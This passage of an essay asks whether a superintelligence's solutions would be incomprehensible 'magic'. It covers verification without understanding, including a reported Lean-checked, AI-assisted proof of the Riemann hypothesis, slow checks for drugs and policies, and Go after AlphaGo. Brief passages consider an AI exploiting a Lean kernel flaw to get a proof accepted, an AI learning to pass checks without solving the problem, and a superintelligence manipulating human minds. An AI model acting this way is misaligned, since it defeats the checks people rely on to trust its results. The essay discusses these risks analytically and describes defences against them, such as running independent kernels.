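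He also compares mathematics with chess, where Magnus Carlsen can't beat the program Stockfish and, he claims, can't even understand what it does or why. Yet he grants that the best players have learned a good deal from such programs. He concludes that learning from a superhuman intelligence is not the same as staying on its level. This is true, but people can understand a solution that they couldn't have found themselves.

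Another of Romero's worries seems more serious. He used to think a few specialists would always translate the AI's discoveries for everyone else, but now he doubts anyone will need them to. If an AI can put its own results to use, people who could have understood those results may never bother to learn why they are true, and so the results would remain magic to them.

Newsletter writer Tomas Pueyo means something quite different by magic in *The Dawn of Magic* (2026). As a child he wondered how a few words could change the physical world. He now thinks it only ever required arranging matter so that it could understand our words and act on them, which doesn't break the laws of physics. He treats prompts, the instructions people type to an AI, as incantations. He says great persuaders were already magicians of this kind, though they needed far more words.

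When someone asks an AI for a website, it may produce ordinary code that any web developer could explain. Magic in Pueyo's sense therefore doesn't require an intelligence gap or a Singularity, although he predicts a Singularity. He notes that the cost of a given task with AI is halving every 100 days, and projects that by mid-2029 intelligence will be doubling every hour, with infinite growth 9 hours later. These figures fit a schedule in which each doubling takes a ninth less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 100 days, the endless series adds up to 900 days. But a task can get cheaper without AI getting more intelligent, and the schedule again requires cycles with no minimum length.

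### An air conditioner in the eleventh century

Yudkowsky has tried to give "magic" a precise meaning with the example of the medieval person and the air conditioner from the previous section. He sets it in the eleventh century in Arbital and in the thirteenth in *AGI Ruin* (Yudkowsky, 2022), a list of reasons to expect AI to kill everyone, but the difference hardly affects the example.

People in the eleventh century who wanted to cool a house might have run cold river water over nearby surfaces. McGill University lists other methods used before air conditioning, including shade, windows on opposite sides of a room, and wind catchers, which trap breezes and channel them through the building. A medieval builder could see why any of these would help, because each starts with something already cool or moving.

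Then someone gives the builders the plan of an air conditioner. Suppose they can make one, though no real workshop of the time could have. The plan shows pumps and pipes, but nothing cold. Most household units circulate a fluid that boils and condenses, but the principle is easier to follow in a machine that uses air, as many airliners' cooling systems do.

1. A pump squeezes air at 25 °C to twice its original pressure. If no heat escapes, the air warms up to about 90 °C.
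2. The hot air flows through a pipe outdoors and cools to about 40 °C, still under pressure.
3. The air expands to its original pressure and pushes a piston as it does so. Its temperature drops to about −16 °C, and it flows into the room.

The temperatures come from a law that relates pressure to temperature. For air that gains or loses no heat while its pressure changes from $P_1$ to $P_2$,

$$\frac{T_2}{T_1} = \left(\frac{P_2}{P_1}\right)^{2/7},$$

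where $T_1$ and $T_2$ are the temperatures before and after, counted from absolute zero (−273 °C). These are ideal figures, and a real machine would cool the air less.

Builders who don't know this law have no reason to expect the air to come out colder than it went in. They could follow the plan exactly, switch on the machine and still be surprised, even if they had never thought cold air impossible. They can see the whole mechanism but don't understand it. Yudkowsky uses "magic" in this sense in *AGI Ruin*, to mean a strategy that people wouldn't understand even if they saw it.

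A teacher could dispel the magic in an afternoon by explaining the missing law, which is that air heats up when squeezed and cools down when it expands and pushes something. The teacher could demonstrate the heating with a fire piston, a closed tube in which a sharp push on a plunger heats the air enough to light tinder. According to LessWrong, the builders would also need to learn how electricity can power the compressor, but they already had water wheels, which could do that job. After the lesson, they could also answer questions the teacher hadn't covered. For example, they could predict that if somebody wrapped the outdoor pipe in wool, the air would keep its heat and come out hardly any cooler than it went in.

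In the chapter that Fabius Maximus' *Arthur C. Clarke* (2017) reprints, Clarke supposes that Archimedes, Leonardo, Galileo and Benjamin Franklin could all have understood a diesel engine or a helicopter once they got over their surprise at the workmanship. But he thinks a television or a nuclear reactor would have been incomprehensible to anyone born before the twentieth century, however educated or intelligent, because they would have lacked the "mental framework". He doesn't blame complexity, since an early atomic bomb merely brings two lumps of metal together.

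This can't be literally true. Lise Meitner, one of the physicists who explained the fission of uranium in 1939, was already 21 when 1900 began. She had to learn a lot of physics that didn't exist when she was a girl, but she did so within one career. Clarke's claim holds for people who haven't been taught the physics. In that respect the reactor is like the air conditioner, though it takes longer to learn how it works.

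Yudkowsky doesn't seem to think the lessons would fail either. In *AGI Ruin* he imagines a textbook from a hundred years in the future and guesses that people could use it to build a safe superintelligence in about six months. He worries about magic that exploits the workings of the human mind, a subject that people understand poorly and that is rich in the sense of the previous section. He points to optical illusions and hypnosis as signs that the mind can respond in ways we wouldn't expect. If a superintelligence discovered how to exploit such responses, people would be helpless even if they were able to learn the laws involved, because no human teacher would know those laws and an AI trying to manipulate people wouldn't teach them.

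### Magic that teaching could not remove

LessWrong compares people facing a power that nobody could explain to them with a chimpanzee facing an air conditioner. The chimpanzee can feel the cold air and may learn which button produces it, but no lesson will teach it the physical law behind the cooling. People would be in the same position if they could operate an AI's device but never learn why it works. Following the steps of another mind's reasoning with pencil and paper wouldn't count as learning, for the same reason that the man in Searle's Chinese room doesn't learn Chinese by following rules for manipulating its symbols.

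One could check whether the lessons are working by testing people on cases the lessons didn't cover, like the pipe in wool. Suppose an AI has designed a new kind of battery. Examiners prepare 100 altered versions, half of which work, and ask a group of chemists to pick out the working ones. Before any lessons, the chemists get 50 right, as they would by guessing. If they get 85 right after a year of lessons from the AI, they have learned a good deal about why the battery works, but if they get only 52, the lessons have failed.

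The chemists could also fail because the teacher is bad or because no general explanation of the battery exists. To rule these out, the examiners could give the same lessons to a second AI that has never seen the battery and can't run simulations of it. If it also scores about 50, the lessons probably contain nothing that would help anyone. If it scores 90 while the chemists stay at 52 year after year, the lessons contain something that the second AI can learn and the chemists can't. That result would apply only to those chemists and those lessons, since someone may still find a better way to explain the battery. But unlike the air conditioner, it would provide some evidence of lasting magic.

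### What the word can hide

It takes years to find out whether a treatment makes people live longer. If someone asks how a superintelligence could still cure ageing within a month, replying that its methods would look like magic to us doesn't explain how. The same reply could be used to defend the claim that it could cure ageing within a week, or raise the dead.

Brooks makes this objection with his story about Newton. Newton knew that prisms work forever, so he might expect the same of the phone, not knowing that it needs recharging. After seeing it give light without fire, he might wonder whether it could also turn lead into gold. People who don't know how something works don't know its limits. Brooks writes that "nothing in the universe is without limit," and argues that claims about a technology indistinguishable from magic can no longer be falsified. When he debates AGI, people tell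 him that he doesn't understand how powerful it will be, which he rightly refuses to count as an argument. Much of what he wrote in 2017 about the limits of AI systems is out of date, but this objection doesn't depend on it.

The Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2025) reports that sober people often object that the feats in question may be physically impossible, in which case intelligence wouldn't help. Speculators reply that everything looks physically impossible to someone 800 IQ points too stupid to work it out. For example, a chimpanzee in a tree might feel safe from humans because it could never have predicted arrows, ladders, chainsaws or helicopters.

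The chimpanzee is wrong to feel safe, but we can't learn from its mistake which of our own beliefs about impossibility are wrong. People have mistaken the possible for the impossible, and also the reverse. In 1775 the Paris Academy of Sciences announced that it would no longer examine designs for perpetual motion machines, and in the two and a half centuries since, better engineers have not built one that works.

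In many other cases, people have wrongly ruled something out. The philosopher Auguste Comte wrote in 1835 that people could never know the chemical composition of the stars, though no physical law supported his claim, and within decades astronomers were reading it from starlight with the spectroscope. Clarke imagines telling a scientist of about 1890 that two pieces of uranium, brought together suddenly, would release as much energy as ten thousand tons of coal. The scientist would have called this magic. He might have argued that energy can't come from nowhere, so it has to come from a chemical reaction, a battery, a coiled spring or some other known source. Physicists still accept that energy is conserved, but the scientist, like the chemist who ruled out making gold, would have been wrong to think that he knew every possible method.

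Physical law limits what a superintelligence could do, but it may allow much more than people expect. How much more depends on the problem, and can sometimes be calculated. When a room is at 25 °C and the air outside is at 35 °C, the second law of thermodynamics allows an air conditioner to move at most about 30 units of heat for each unit of energy it uses. A good household unit moves about 4. A superintelligence might design one seven times as efficient, by methods no engineer has thought of. Anyone who claims that it could design one a hundred times as efficient is claiming that the second law is wrong.

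In *Intelligence Is Not Magic, But Your Threshold For "Magic" Is Pretty Low*, the blogger Expertium accepts that no intelligence can override the laws of physics, but points out that even humans do things that look impossible. Stephen Wiltshire drew a nineteen-foot panorama of New York after twenty minutes in a helicopter. Magnus Carlsen has played chess against ten people at once while blindfolded. Trevor Rainbolt, who identifies places from photographs, has recognised Indonesia from a photograph showing only blue sky, although judging that feat would require knowing how often he gets such photographs wrong.

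These examples are good evidence that a superintelligence could do very strange things, since people thought the effects were impossible. But they give no reason to think we couldn't understand its methods. Carlsen, for instance, can explain his moves after a blindfold game as well as after any other.

Magic in fantasy novels often has limits. The Berkman Klein Center's *AI is Magic* (2026) describes a 2026 Harvard workshop where small groups compared AI with the magic in different books, asking who has access to it, what it takes to use it and where its limits are. In Christopher Paolini's *Eragon*, for instance, every spell draws energy from the caster's body or surroundings. Someone who predicts magic from a superintelligence should be able to answer the same questions. Pueyo writes that with the right prompt "you can literally build anything you want", but he leaves out the energy, materials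 and time it would take.

Calling something magic may also stop people from looking for an explanation. The blogger apenwarr, in *It's a bird, it's a plane, it's* (2023), defines magical thinking as a tendency to treat something as magic instead of trying to understand it. Its critics assume that understanding the mechanism would improve people's predictions, but apenwarr doubts this for AI, because knowing how transistors work doesn't explain why Siri, Apple's voice assistant, is so poor, and knowing about cell membranes doesn't explain frogs. But biologists do explain a lot about frogs by studying their muscles, diet and ancestors. apenwarr's examples are therefore a reason to look for explanations at the right level instead of settling for "magic".

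### What would count against the magic claim

The claim that a superintelligence's solutions would look like magic has to mean that some important solutions would resist explanation, and that these would become more common as AI becomes more capable. It can't be true of every solution, because a superintelligence asked for 17 times 23 would give the ordinary answer, 391.

People could test the claim in that form. Each year, judges could choose several hundred open problems in advance, so that nobody can select baffling or easy cases afterwards, and keep those that an AI solves but no person has. Specialists would study each solution for two years with the AI's help, then take a test on altered cases like the one for the battery. If they fail on 5 per cent of the solutions from this year's AI, 20 per cent from one three years later and 60 per cent from the next, that would support the magic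 claim. If the failure rate stays at 5 per cent or falls while the AIs become far more capable, perhaps because they also get better at explaining, that would be evidence against it.

A believer could still say that the next AI will produce solutions nobody can understand, and no finite series of tests can rule that out. But a believer who says this after every test, with no new reason to expect the next AI to be different, is treating each solution people understand as proof that the AI wasn't yet sufficiently advanced.

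## Checking a solution without understanding it

The number 8,051 equals 83 × 97. Anyone who can multiply can confirm this in a minute, but the multiplication doesn't show how somebody found the two factors. They may have tried prime numbers in order until the 23rd worked, or noticed that 8,051 is 90² − 7², which equals (90 − 7) × (90 + 7). A person who would never have thought of either method can still tell that the answer is right.

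Premise 4 is that people can't understand solutions from across the intelligence gap. But verifying a solution, which means establishing that it is correct, doesn't always require understanding why it works. The premise is alarming partly because it suggests that people would be unable to judge the solutions and would have to take the AI's word for them. For some kinds of problem, however, verification takes very little work.

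### Answers that are easy to check

Computer scientists use the name NP for a large class of yes-or-no problems of this kind. Whenever the answer is yes, there is a certificate that a computer can check quickly, where "quickly" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. In symbols, let $L$ be the set of all questions of one type whose answer is yes. Then $L$ is in NP if there are a fast checking program $V$ and a polynomial $p$ such that

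$$x \in L \iff \text{there is a } w \text{ with } |w| \le p(|x|) \text{ and } V(x,w) = \text{accept}.$$

Here $x$ is the question, $w$ is the certificate, and the bars stand for length. For the question "Does 8,051 have a factor between 2 and 90?", the number 83 is a certificate.

Finding a certificate can be much harder than checking one. A computer can multiply two 300-digit primes in far less than a second, but no published method could recover well-chosen primes from their product within a lifetime on today's computers. The unsolved P versus NP problem is whether every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly. Most computer scientists expect the answer to be no.

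The definition requires a certificate only when the answer is yes. Suppose an AI gives a delivery company a route through 60 towns and claims that it is shorter than 5,000 kilometres. A clerk can check this by adding up the distances. If the AI claims instead that no shorter route exists, adding up the distances doesn't prove it. There are about 7 × 10⁷⁹ other routes, too many to check one by one, and nobody knows a short certificate that works for every claim of this kind. So people can quickly check that a solution is good enough, but often not that it is the best one.

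Formal proofs in mathematics are certificates too. If the question is whether a statement has a formal proof of at most a million lines, the certificate is the proof, which a computer can check line by line. In 1956, years before anyone had defined NP, Gödel wrote to von Neumann to ask how quickly a machine could find such proofs.

### Proofs that give nothing away

Someone who has a certificate can study it and perhaps learn something from it, but a proof can also convey nothing beyond the truth of the claim. The computer scientists Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff showed this in 1985 and called such proofs zero-knowledge proofs.

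Oded Goldreich, Micali and Avi Wigderson published a standard example soon afterwards. It uses a map with, say, 100 borders between countries. The prover claims that she can colour the map with only three colours so that neighbours always differ, which is possible for only some maps. She wants to convince a checker without showing him the colouring.

1. Out of his sight, she swaps the three colours at random (all the red countries might become blue, and so on), colours the map and covers every country.
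2. He picks a border.
3. She uncovers the two countries on either side, and he sees whether their colours differ.

They repeat this many times, and she swaps the colours again each time. If she is lying, at least one border must fail the check in every round, so he has at least a 1 per cent chance of catching her each time. Her chance of getting through $n$ rounds undetected is at most $0.99^n$, about one in 23,000 after 1,000 rounds and one in 540 million after 2,000.

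If the prover is honest, the checker only ever sees two different colours in random order. He could have produced the same record by himself with a die. A proof is zero-knowledge if the checker could have generated everything he saw without the prover's help. A film of the session would therefore convince nobody else, because the two of them could have agreed in advance which borders he would pick.

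Goldreich and colleagues also showed that, given secure encryption, every claim in NP has a proof like this. Someone with a formal proof of a theorem could therefore convince others that the theorem is true without revealing any of the proof's steps. A checker could become as confident as he liked without learning why the theorem is true. He would still have to understand the claim and why the procedure catches liars.

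Asking questions also lets people check more. In 1990 Adi Shamir proved that a checker with an ordinary computer can question an enormously powerful but untrusted prover and reliably find out things that probably have no short certificate, such as which side wins a board game with a limited number of moves.

### The four-colour theorem

Four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries have different colours. Mathematicians had suspected this since 1852, and Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken of the University of Illinois proved it with a computer in 1976. They listed nearly 2,000 arrangements of countries and showed that every map contains at least one of them. In over a thousand hours of calculation, the computer then confirmed that one could always shrink a map containing one of these arrangements and turn a four-colouring of the smaller map into a four-colouring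 of the original. A smallest map that needs five colours therefore couldn't contain any of the arrangements. Since every map contains at least one, no map needs five colours.

Nobody could read the whole calculation, although anyone can follow this outline. The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that this changed what mathematicians mean by a proof. A traditional proof is surveyable, meaning that a mathematician can read and understand all of it. The four-colour proof had a gap that only a computer's results could fill. Tymoczko thought this made the proof partly an experiment, so that people knew the theorem somewhat as they know facts in physics.

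Tymoczko illustrated this with a story about mathematicians on Mars. One of them, Simon, a genius, has proved so many theorems in the ordinary way that the others come to accept "Simon says" as a step in a proof. Tymoczko thought an appeal to a computer has the same form. The difference is that people have good reasons to trust computers.

The philosopher Paul Teller replied in 1980 that people need surveyability to check a proof, but that it isn't part of what makes something a proof. He argued that mathematicians had found a new way to check proofs without changing the concept of proof. This seems the better account, but it doesn't answer Tymoczko's question of why anyone should trust the new way.

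Part of the answer came from proof assistants, programs that check every logical step of a proof written in a formal language. Unlike Appel and Haken's program, which worked for only one theorem, the same proof assistant can be used for every theorem, so thousands of people use it and have many chances to notice its mistakes. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) lists the four-colour theorem among those that people have since formalised.

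Hales preferred machine checking because of his experience with his own proof. In 1998 he and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, that no way of stacking spheres is denser than the way greengrocers stack oranges. According to Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática*, twelve referees spent four years on it and said they were "99 per cent" sure it was correct. Hales then started a project to have a computer check the whole proof, and the project ran from 2003 to 2014.

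People also checked proofs they didn't fully understand before AI could write proofs. The mathematician Peter Scholze still had doubts about one of his proofs, and in 2020 he challenged users of Lean, the most popular proof assistant, to check it. Lean FRO (2026), the non-profit that develops Lean, says that Johan Commelin's team verified and even simplified the proof without fully understanding it. But Scholze understood it well enough to write it.

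### The Riemann hypothesis

In November 2026 there was a case where even that was missing. The Riemann hypothesis, another of the Millennium Prize Problems, concerns the zeta function,

$$\zeta(s) = 1 + \frac{1}{2^s} + \frac{1}{3^s} + \frac{1}{4^s} + \dots$$

The formula works for complex numbers $s$ whose real part is above 1, and mathematicians have a standard way to extend the function to every other complex number except 1. The extended function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all its other zeros have real part ½. These zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread, so the hypothesis implies that a certain smooth formula estimates the number of primes very accurately. There are about 2.2 × 10¹⁸ primes below 10²⁰, and if the hypothesis is true, this estimate is off by less than one part in a hundred million.

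On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released what he believed to be a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which he had found together with Claude. It also covers the generalised Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet *L*-functions, which are close relatives of the zeta function. He published a short note and about 17 million lines of Lean code, but no proof that a person could read. In the note, Alpöge says he steered the work towards combining two ideas that had succeeded in a simpler setting, and that Claude then "far outpaced" him. He admits that he is presenting a complete argument "before having mastered a massive neighbourhood around its mathematics", and he knows little about one of the main fields it draws on. For the parts where Claude is the expert, he says he is paraphrasing a machine-written summary that "might make zero sense".

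The note also mentions a written version of more than 250,000 pages. The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* repeats that figure as the length of a real attempt at a readable proof, but Alpöge later explained that it was a joke, according to Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle*. He said of the Lean code he did release, "The Lean is full of garbage obviously, but compiles."

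The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities issued a joint statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), declaring "full confidence" that the proof was correct. (Mathlib is a shared library of mathematics built by Lean users.)

### Four questions about a checked proof

The communities based their verdict on four criteria. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, had set them out eight days before the release in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), because "the proof is checked in Lean" can mean less than it seems to.

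#### Does the formal statement say what people mean by it?

Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a statement, but a person has to decide whether it is the right statement. On Xena, Buzzard gives a short piece of code that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that $a^n + b^n$ never equals $c^n$ for positive whole numbers $a$, $b$ and $c$ when $n$ is at least 3. But Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement in the code is false. This mistake does little harm, because nobody will be able to prove the false statement. A mistake that makes the statement too weak is worse. If the code covered only $n = 4$, a case Fermat proved himself, Lean would accept a valid proof of far less than the theorem.

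This is a practical concern. OpenAI released 722 mathematical papers in October, and Buzzard counted 290 theorems in them that came with Lean code. In about 38 cases, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never claimed it did.

For the Riemann hypothesis, the statement was already in Mathlib, where experts had vetted it long before there was a proof. It fits on one line. In ordinary notation, it is

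$$\text{if } \zeta(s) = 0,\ s \notin \{-2, -4, -6, \dots\} \text{ and } s \neq 1, \text{ then } \operatorname{Re}(s) = \tfrac12.$$

The zeta function has no value at 1, but functions in Lean need a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns it one there. The condition $s \neq 1$ keeps this arbitrary choice from affecting the hypothesis. A reader has to understand details like this to know what Lean has certified.

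The statement isn't always so short. The AI company Axiom recently announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem about the building blocks of symmetry. The definitions needed just to state it take up around 5,600 lines, and Buzzard hadn't met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system managed to prove it.

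#### Does the code compile?

Compiling the code means running it through Lean from start to finish to see whether any step fails. Dozens of people did this with Alpöge's library and obtained the same file of raw proof steps. Compiling takes a powerful computer, and people who don't have one need to trust someone who does. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his own machine ran out of memory. He refused to say anything about the proof until the company lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

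#### Does the code prove that statement?

A library of 17 million lines can contain its own definitions and notation, so a line near the end that looks like the Riemann hypothesis might mean something else. To rule this out, the communities wrote a separate file containing only Mathlib's version of the statement. Two independent tools then compared that statement with the theorem Alpöge's code proves and found an exact match.

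#### Is the proof valid?

A large part of Lean translates what people or AIs write into a minimal logical language, and a small part, the kernel, checks each step in that language. Xataka compares the kernel to an auditor, who can tell whether the accounts balance without knowing the business.

But the kernel that checks the proof could make mistakes. Leonardo de Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, writes that AI agents are very effective at finding flaws in software, including Lean's kernel, which he created. In August 2026 he published two reports on such flaws. So besides the risk of accidental slips in a proof, an AI trying to get a proof accepted might find a flaw in the kernel and exploit it.

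The communities addressed this risk by running several kernels, written by different people in different programming languages. A trick that gets past one is unlikely to get past the others. Michael Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports a separate check at the University of Waterloo, in which a kernel called nanoda checked all 1,484,729 definitions and intermediate results behind the theorems and found no errors. He also confirmed that the proof assumes nothing beyond Lean's three standard axioms.

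One of the other kernels, con-leche, comes with a formal proof that it can't accept a false theorem if ordinary set theory is consistent. De Moura reports that Claude wrote both the kernel and this proof, under heavy human supervision. So Claude helped find the Riemann proof and also built one of the programs that checked it. This would be a serious weakness if con-leche were the only checker, but people wrote other kernels without Claude, and Lean's official kernel checked con-leche's own proof. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* adds that Lean and Claude are very different kinds of software, since Lean's kernel follows fixed rules and Claude is statistical.

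More checkers help only up to a point. Suppose each of four kernels has a one-in-a-thousand chance of accepting this proof if it is wrong. If these chances are independent, all four would accept it only once in 10¹² such cases. But a one-in-a-million chance of a mistake that affects all four, perhaps in their shared logic, would be a million times greater, and a fifth kernel would barely reduce it. Con-leche's proof helps here because it covers the logic itself. The main remaining assumption is that set theory is consistent, and an inconsistency there would undermine much more of mathematics than the Riemann hypothesis. Andrew Sutherland, who ran the checks at MIT, put the chance of something wrong at "approximately zero", according to Xataka.

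To accept the result, people need to understand one line and the definitions behind it, and have some idea of why the kernels are reliable. They also have to trust the computers and, unless they repeat the checks themselves, the people who ran the checks. They don't have to trust Alpöge or Claude, or understand any of the 17 million lines.

### Who was satisfied

People had checked the proof within a day, which is the second of the four levels of following. Nobody had reached the third. James Maynard, an Oxford mathematician and Fields Medalist, was "super excited" but found it "slightly unsatisfying" that the proof came from AI, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). He noted that no human fully understood the proof yet. He also expected that it could rank among the greatest results in mathematics once people understood it, The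 Algorithmic Bridge reports.

In the same article, however, Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University says that science is about the question "why?" and that this proof "doesn't answer it at all". Brian Conrad of Stanford calls it "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof without fully understanding it. None of the mathematicians quoted there argues that the hypothesis might still be false.

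The Clay Mathematics Institute, which set up the Millennium Prizes, had not decided by early December whether to award the million dollars. Its president, Martin Bridson, called the announcement one of "historic significance" and said the rules date from "a pre-AI era". They require publication, at least two years of scrutiny and general acceptance by mathematicians. In its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), dated 4 December, the institute accepts that the proof has passed formal verification but expects an arduous journey to "the required state of rigorous human understanding". It says its rules rest on correctness and on the broad acceptance that comes from understanding. The Lean checks largely settle the question of correctness.

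### Is it a proof if nobody understands it?

In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, the philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Duede go further than Tymoczko. They argue that for most of history, people could prove a theorem only if they grasped the ideas that make it true, and they could share those ideas with others. A proof also gives readers reasons they can, in principle, check themselves instead of taking someone's word. Ordinary proofs have gaps and small mistakes, and the usual explanation of why they are still reliable is that people could turn them into formal proofs, which makes the formal proof look like the ideal. De Toffoli and Duede reject that ideal now that AI produces formal proofs nobody can read. They want "proof" to mean something shareable and intelligible that gives people insight, which Alpöge's code so far does not.

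Hales instead cares that mathematics is consistent and reliable enough for science and civilisation to build on. By that standard, a certified result is as good as any other. The Algorithmic Bridge likewise grants that people don't know the "hows" or "whys" of the Riemann hypothesis, but says that they now know it is true.

Mathematicians have shown that many other statements are true if the Riemann hypothesis or its generalised form is true. One example is a test for prime numbers. To test an odd number $n$, a computer runs a short calculation for each whole number from 2 up to $2(\ln n)^2$. Failing any of these shows that $n$ is not prime and, if the generalised hypothesis is true, passing them all shows that it is. For a 300-digit number, the test takes fewer than a million calculations. Mathematicians later found a test that doesn't need the hypothesis, but it is slower in practice. Someone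 who uses the first test needs the hypothesis to be true but doesn't need to know why it is true.

De Toffoli and Duede's point about checking a proof by oneself also depends on which version of the proof one considers. Reading 17 million lines at a minute each, eight hours a day and 250 days a year, would take a person about 140 years. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic posted a version of about 76,000 lines, again with Claude's help, and it passed the same kinds of checks. A person could read that version in under eight months at the same pace, though she might not understand it afterwards.

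A mathematician who doesn't want to spend eight months reading a proof can run a proof-checking kernel or write her own, so nobody has to believe the Riemann hypothesis just because Claude says it is true. She is in a much better position than the Martians, who couldn't inspect the steps of Simon's reasoning and had only his record to go on.

People still have a practical reason to want to understand a proof, even if it comes with a certificate that it is correct. After Andrew Wiles announced his proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1993, a referee found a gap. Wiles understood the ideas well enough to repair it with Richard Taylor the following year. If someone found a gap in a proof that no one understood, people wouldn't know whether it was minor or fatal, and might have to ask the AI.

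### Solutions with no cheap check

The Riemann case is unusual because in mathematics people can state a claim exactly and have a machine check the whole argument for it. For most other problems, checking takes longer, and sometimes far longer than anyone can wait.

| Claim | How people could check it | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 8,051 = 83 × 97 | Multiply | A minute |
| The Riemann hypothesis is true | Run nanoda on the compiled proof | 28 minutes with 80 processor threads, according to Xataka |
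| A new battery survives 1,000 charges | Build one and charge it twice a day | About 16 months |
| A drug harms fewer than 1 patient in 10,000 | Follow 30,000 patients | As long as the harm takes to appear |
| A reform adds 0.3 percentage points to annual growth | Compare growth with and without it | Possibly more than a century |

The battery is a fairly easy case. Nobody needs to know why it works to see that it still holds its charge.

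One difficulty in testing a drug is that rare harms may not show up in a trial. If each patient has a chance $p$ of suffering a harm, the chance that no one in a trial of $n$ patients suffers it is $(1-p)^n$. This is below 5 per cent only if $n$ is at least about $3/p$. To rule out a harm that affects more than one patient in 10,000, a company therefore needs a trial of around 30,000 patients in which no one suffers it.

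Late harm is even harder to detect, because adding patients to a trial doesn't make the harm appear sooner. From the 1940s, doctors gave many pregnant women diethylstilbestrol, a synthetic hormone that was supposed to prevent miscarriage. In 1971 researchers linked it to a rare cancer in the women's daughters, typically in their teens or early twenties. A 1950 trial that followed every pregnant woman in America for ten years would still have missed the cancer.

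Suppose a superintelligence designs a drug against ageing and says it is safe for fifty years. It could supply a formal proof that the drug does no harm in a simulated body, and Lean could check that proof overnight. But somebody would still have to establish that the simulation behaves like real bodies in every way that matters. This is Buzzard's first question again, whether the formal statement matches what people mean. Experts could answer it for the Riemann hypothesis by reading one line of code and some definitions. There is no such definition of a human body, and people who don't understand how the drug works wouldn't know which parts of the simulation to doubt.

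Understanding how a solution works can replace part of a long trial. If chemists know that a drug breaks down within a day into two substances that are already common in the blood, they have a reason to expect no harm twenty years later, and they can test the breakdown in a week. An AI that explains how its drug works gives people smaller claims like this one, some of which they can check. If nobody can follow the explanation, they have to rely on the trial, which may take decades.

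Policies are even harder to check, because people can't see what would have happened without them. Suppose an AI recommends a tax reform that raises annual growth by 0.3 percentage points, in a country where growth typically varies by 2 points from year to year. Even if economists knew exactly what average growth would have been without the reform, they would need nearly 180 years of data before the difference was twice its standard error. They could learn faster by trying the reform in only some towns, but a country can't test a new constitution or a peace treaty that way. People may also disagree about whether a reform that raises growth and widens inequality is a success, even when both effects have been measured correctly.

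The magic claim is strongest in these cases, because people who can't understand a solution may also be unable to judge it in time. They would have to rely on the AI's record, as in the example of Simon on Mars. Hundreds of correct theorems are good evidence that an AI can prove theorems. They are much weaker evidence that its tax policy is good, just as a chess rating doesn't show that a machine can design a reactor. A record of checked answers has another problem. If developers train an AI by rewarding solutions that pass a check, it may learn to pass the check rather than to solve the problem, and they have had no way to correct it where there is no check.

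A government could still introduce the AI's reform in stages and stop if something went wrong. Doctors and patients often try a new drug the same way. This protects people from harm that appears early and is reversible, so it would have done little for the daughters of women who took diethylstilbestrol.

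## Whether explanation can restore understanding

In November 2026 mathematicians had a checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis that nobody understood. Premise 4 is the stronger claim that people would still fail to understand after years of study with an AI willing to explain.

In what follows, regardless of how sure she feels, a person understands a solution if she can, without the AI's help, explain why it works, adapt its main idea to another problem, and apply it to a case nobody has shown her.

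The first $n$ odd numbers add up to $n^2$, as in 1 + 3 + 5 + 7 = 16. Anyone can verify this with algebra, since adding the next odd number, $2n+1$, to $n^2$ gives $(n+1)^2$. Someone who understands it may picture a square of dots that grows by an L-shaped border each time. She can then work out that the odd numbers from 21 to 39 add up to 20² − 10² = 300. She can also adapt the idea by putting the border around all four sides, which shows that 1 + 8 + 16 + 24 = 7². Someone may manage the first calculation but not the second, so understanding comes in degrees.

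### Go after AlphaGo

The board game Go offers ten years of evidence. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, played five games against Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players. On move 37 of the second game, it placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, diagonally next to one of Lee's. Teachers advised against this because it lets the opponent take territory along the fourth line. Commentators at first thought the move was a mistake, and AlphaGo estimated a one in ten thousand chance that a human professional would play it. AlphaGo won that game and the match, four games to one.

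Fan Hui, a European champion who had lost to AlphaGo the previous autumn, called the move beautiful and said it was not a human move. Professionals later explained that AlphaGo gave up some territory at the side for influence over the centre, where the stone worked together with others. Players also began to try similar moves. This explanation gives only some understanding, because many bad moves also build influence, and nobody can work through enough continuations to show why this one was good.

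Shin and colleagues measured the wider effect in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (*PNAS*, 2023). They used a strong Go program to assess more than 5.8 million moves played by professionals between 1950 and 2021. For each move, the program estimated the player's chance of winning after that move and after the move it preferred. A smaller difference meant a better move. By this measure, human play improved little in the decades before AlphaGo and markedly afterward. Players also made more moves that broke with all earlier games, and these new moves were better than the new moves made before AlphaGo.

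The measure is based on agreement with a program, so a player who memorises the program's recommended openings scores well without understanding them. A separate study by Choi and colleagues found the largest improvement early in the game, where memorising helps most. The better new moves are some evidence against memorisation as the explanation, although a player can also prepare a new move at home with the program.

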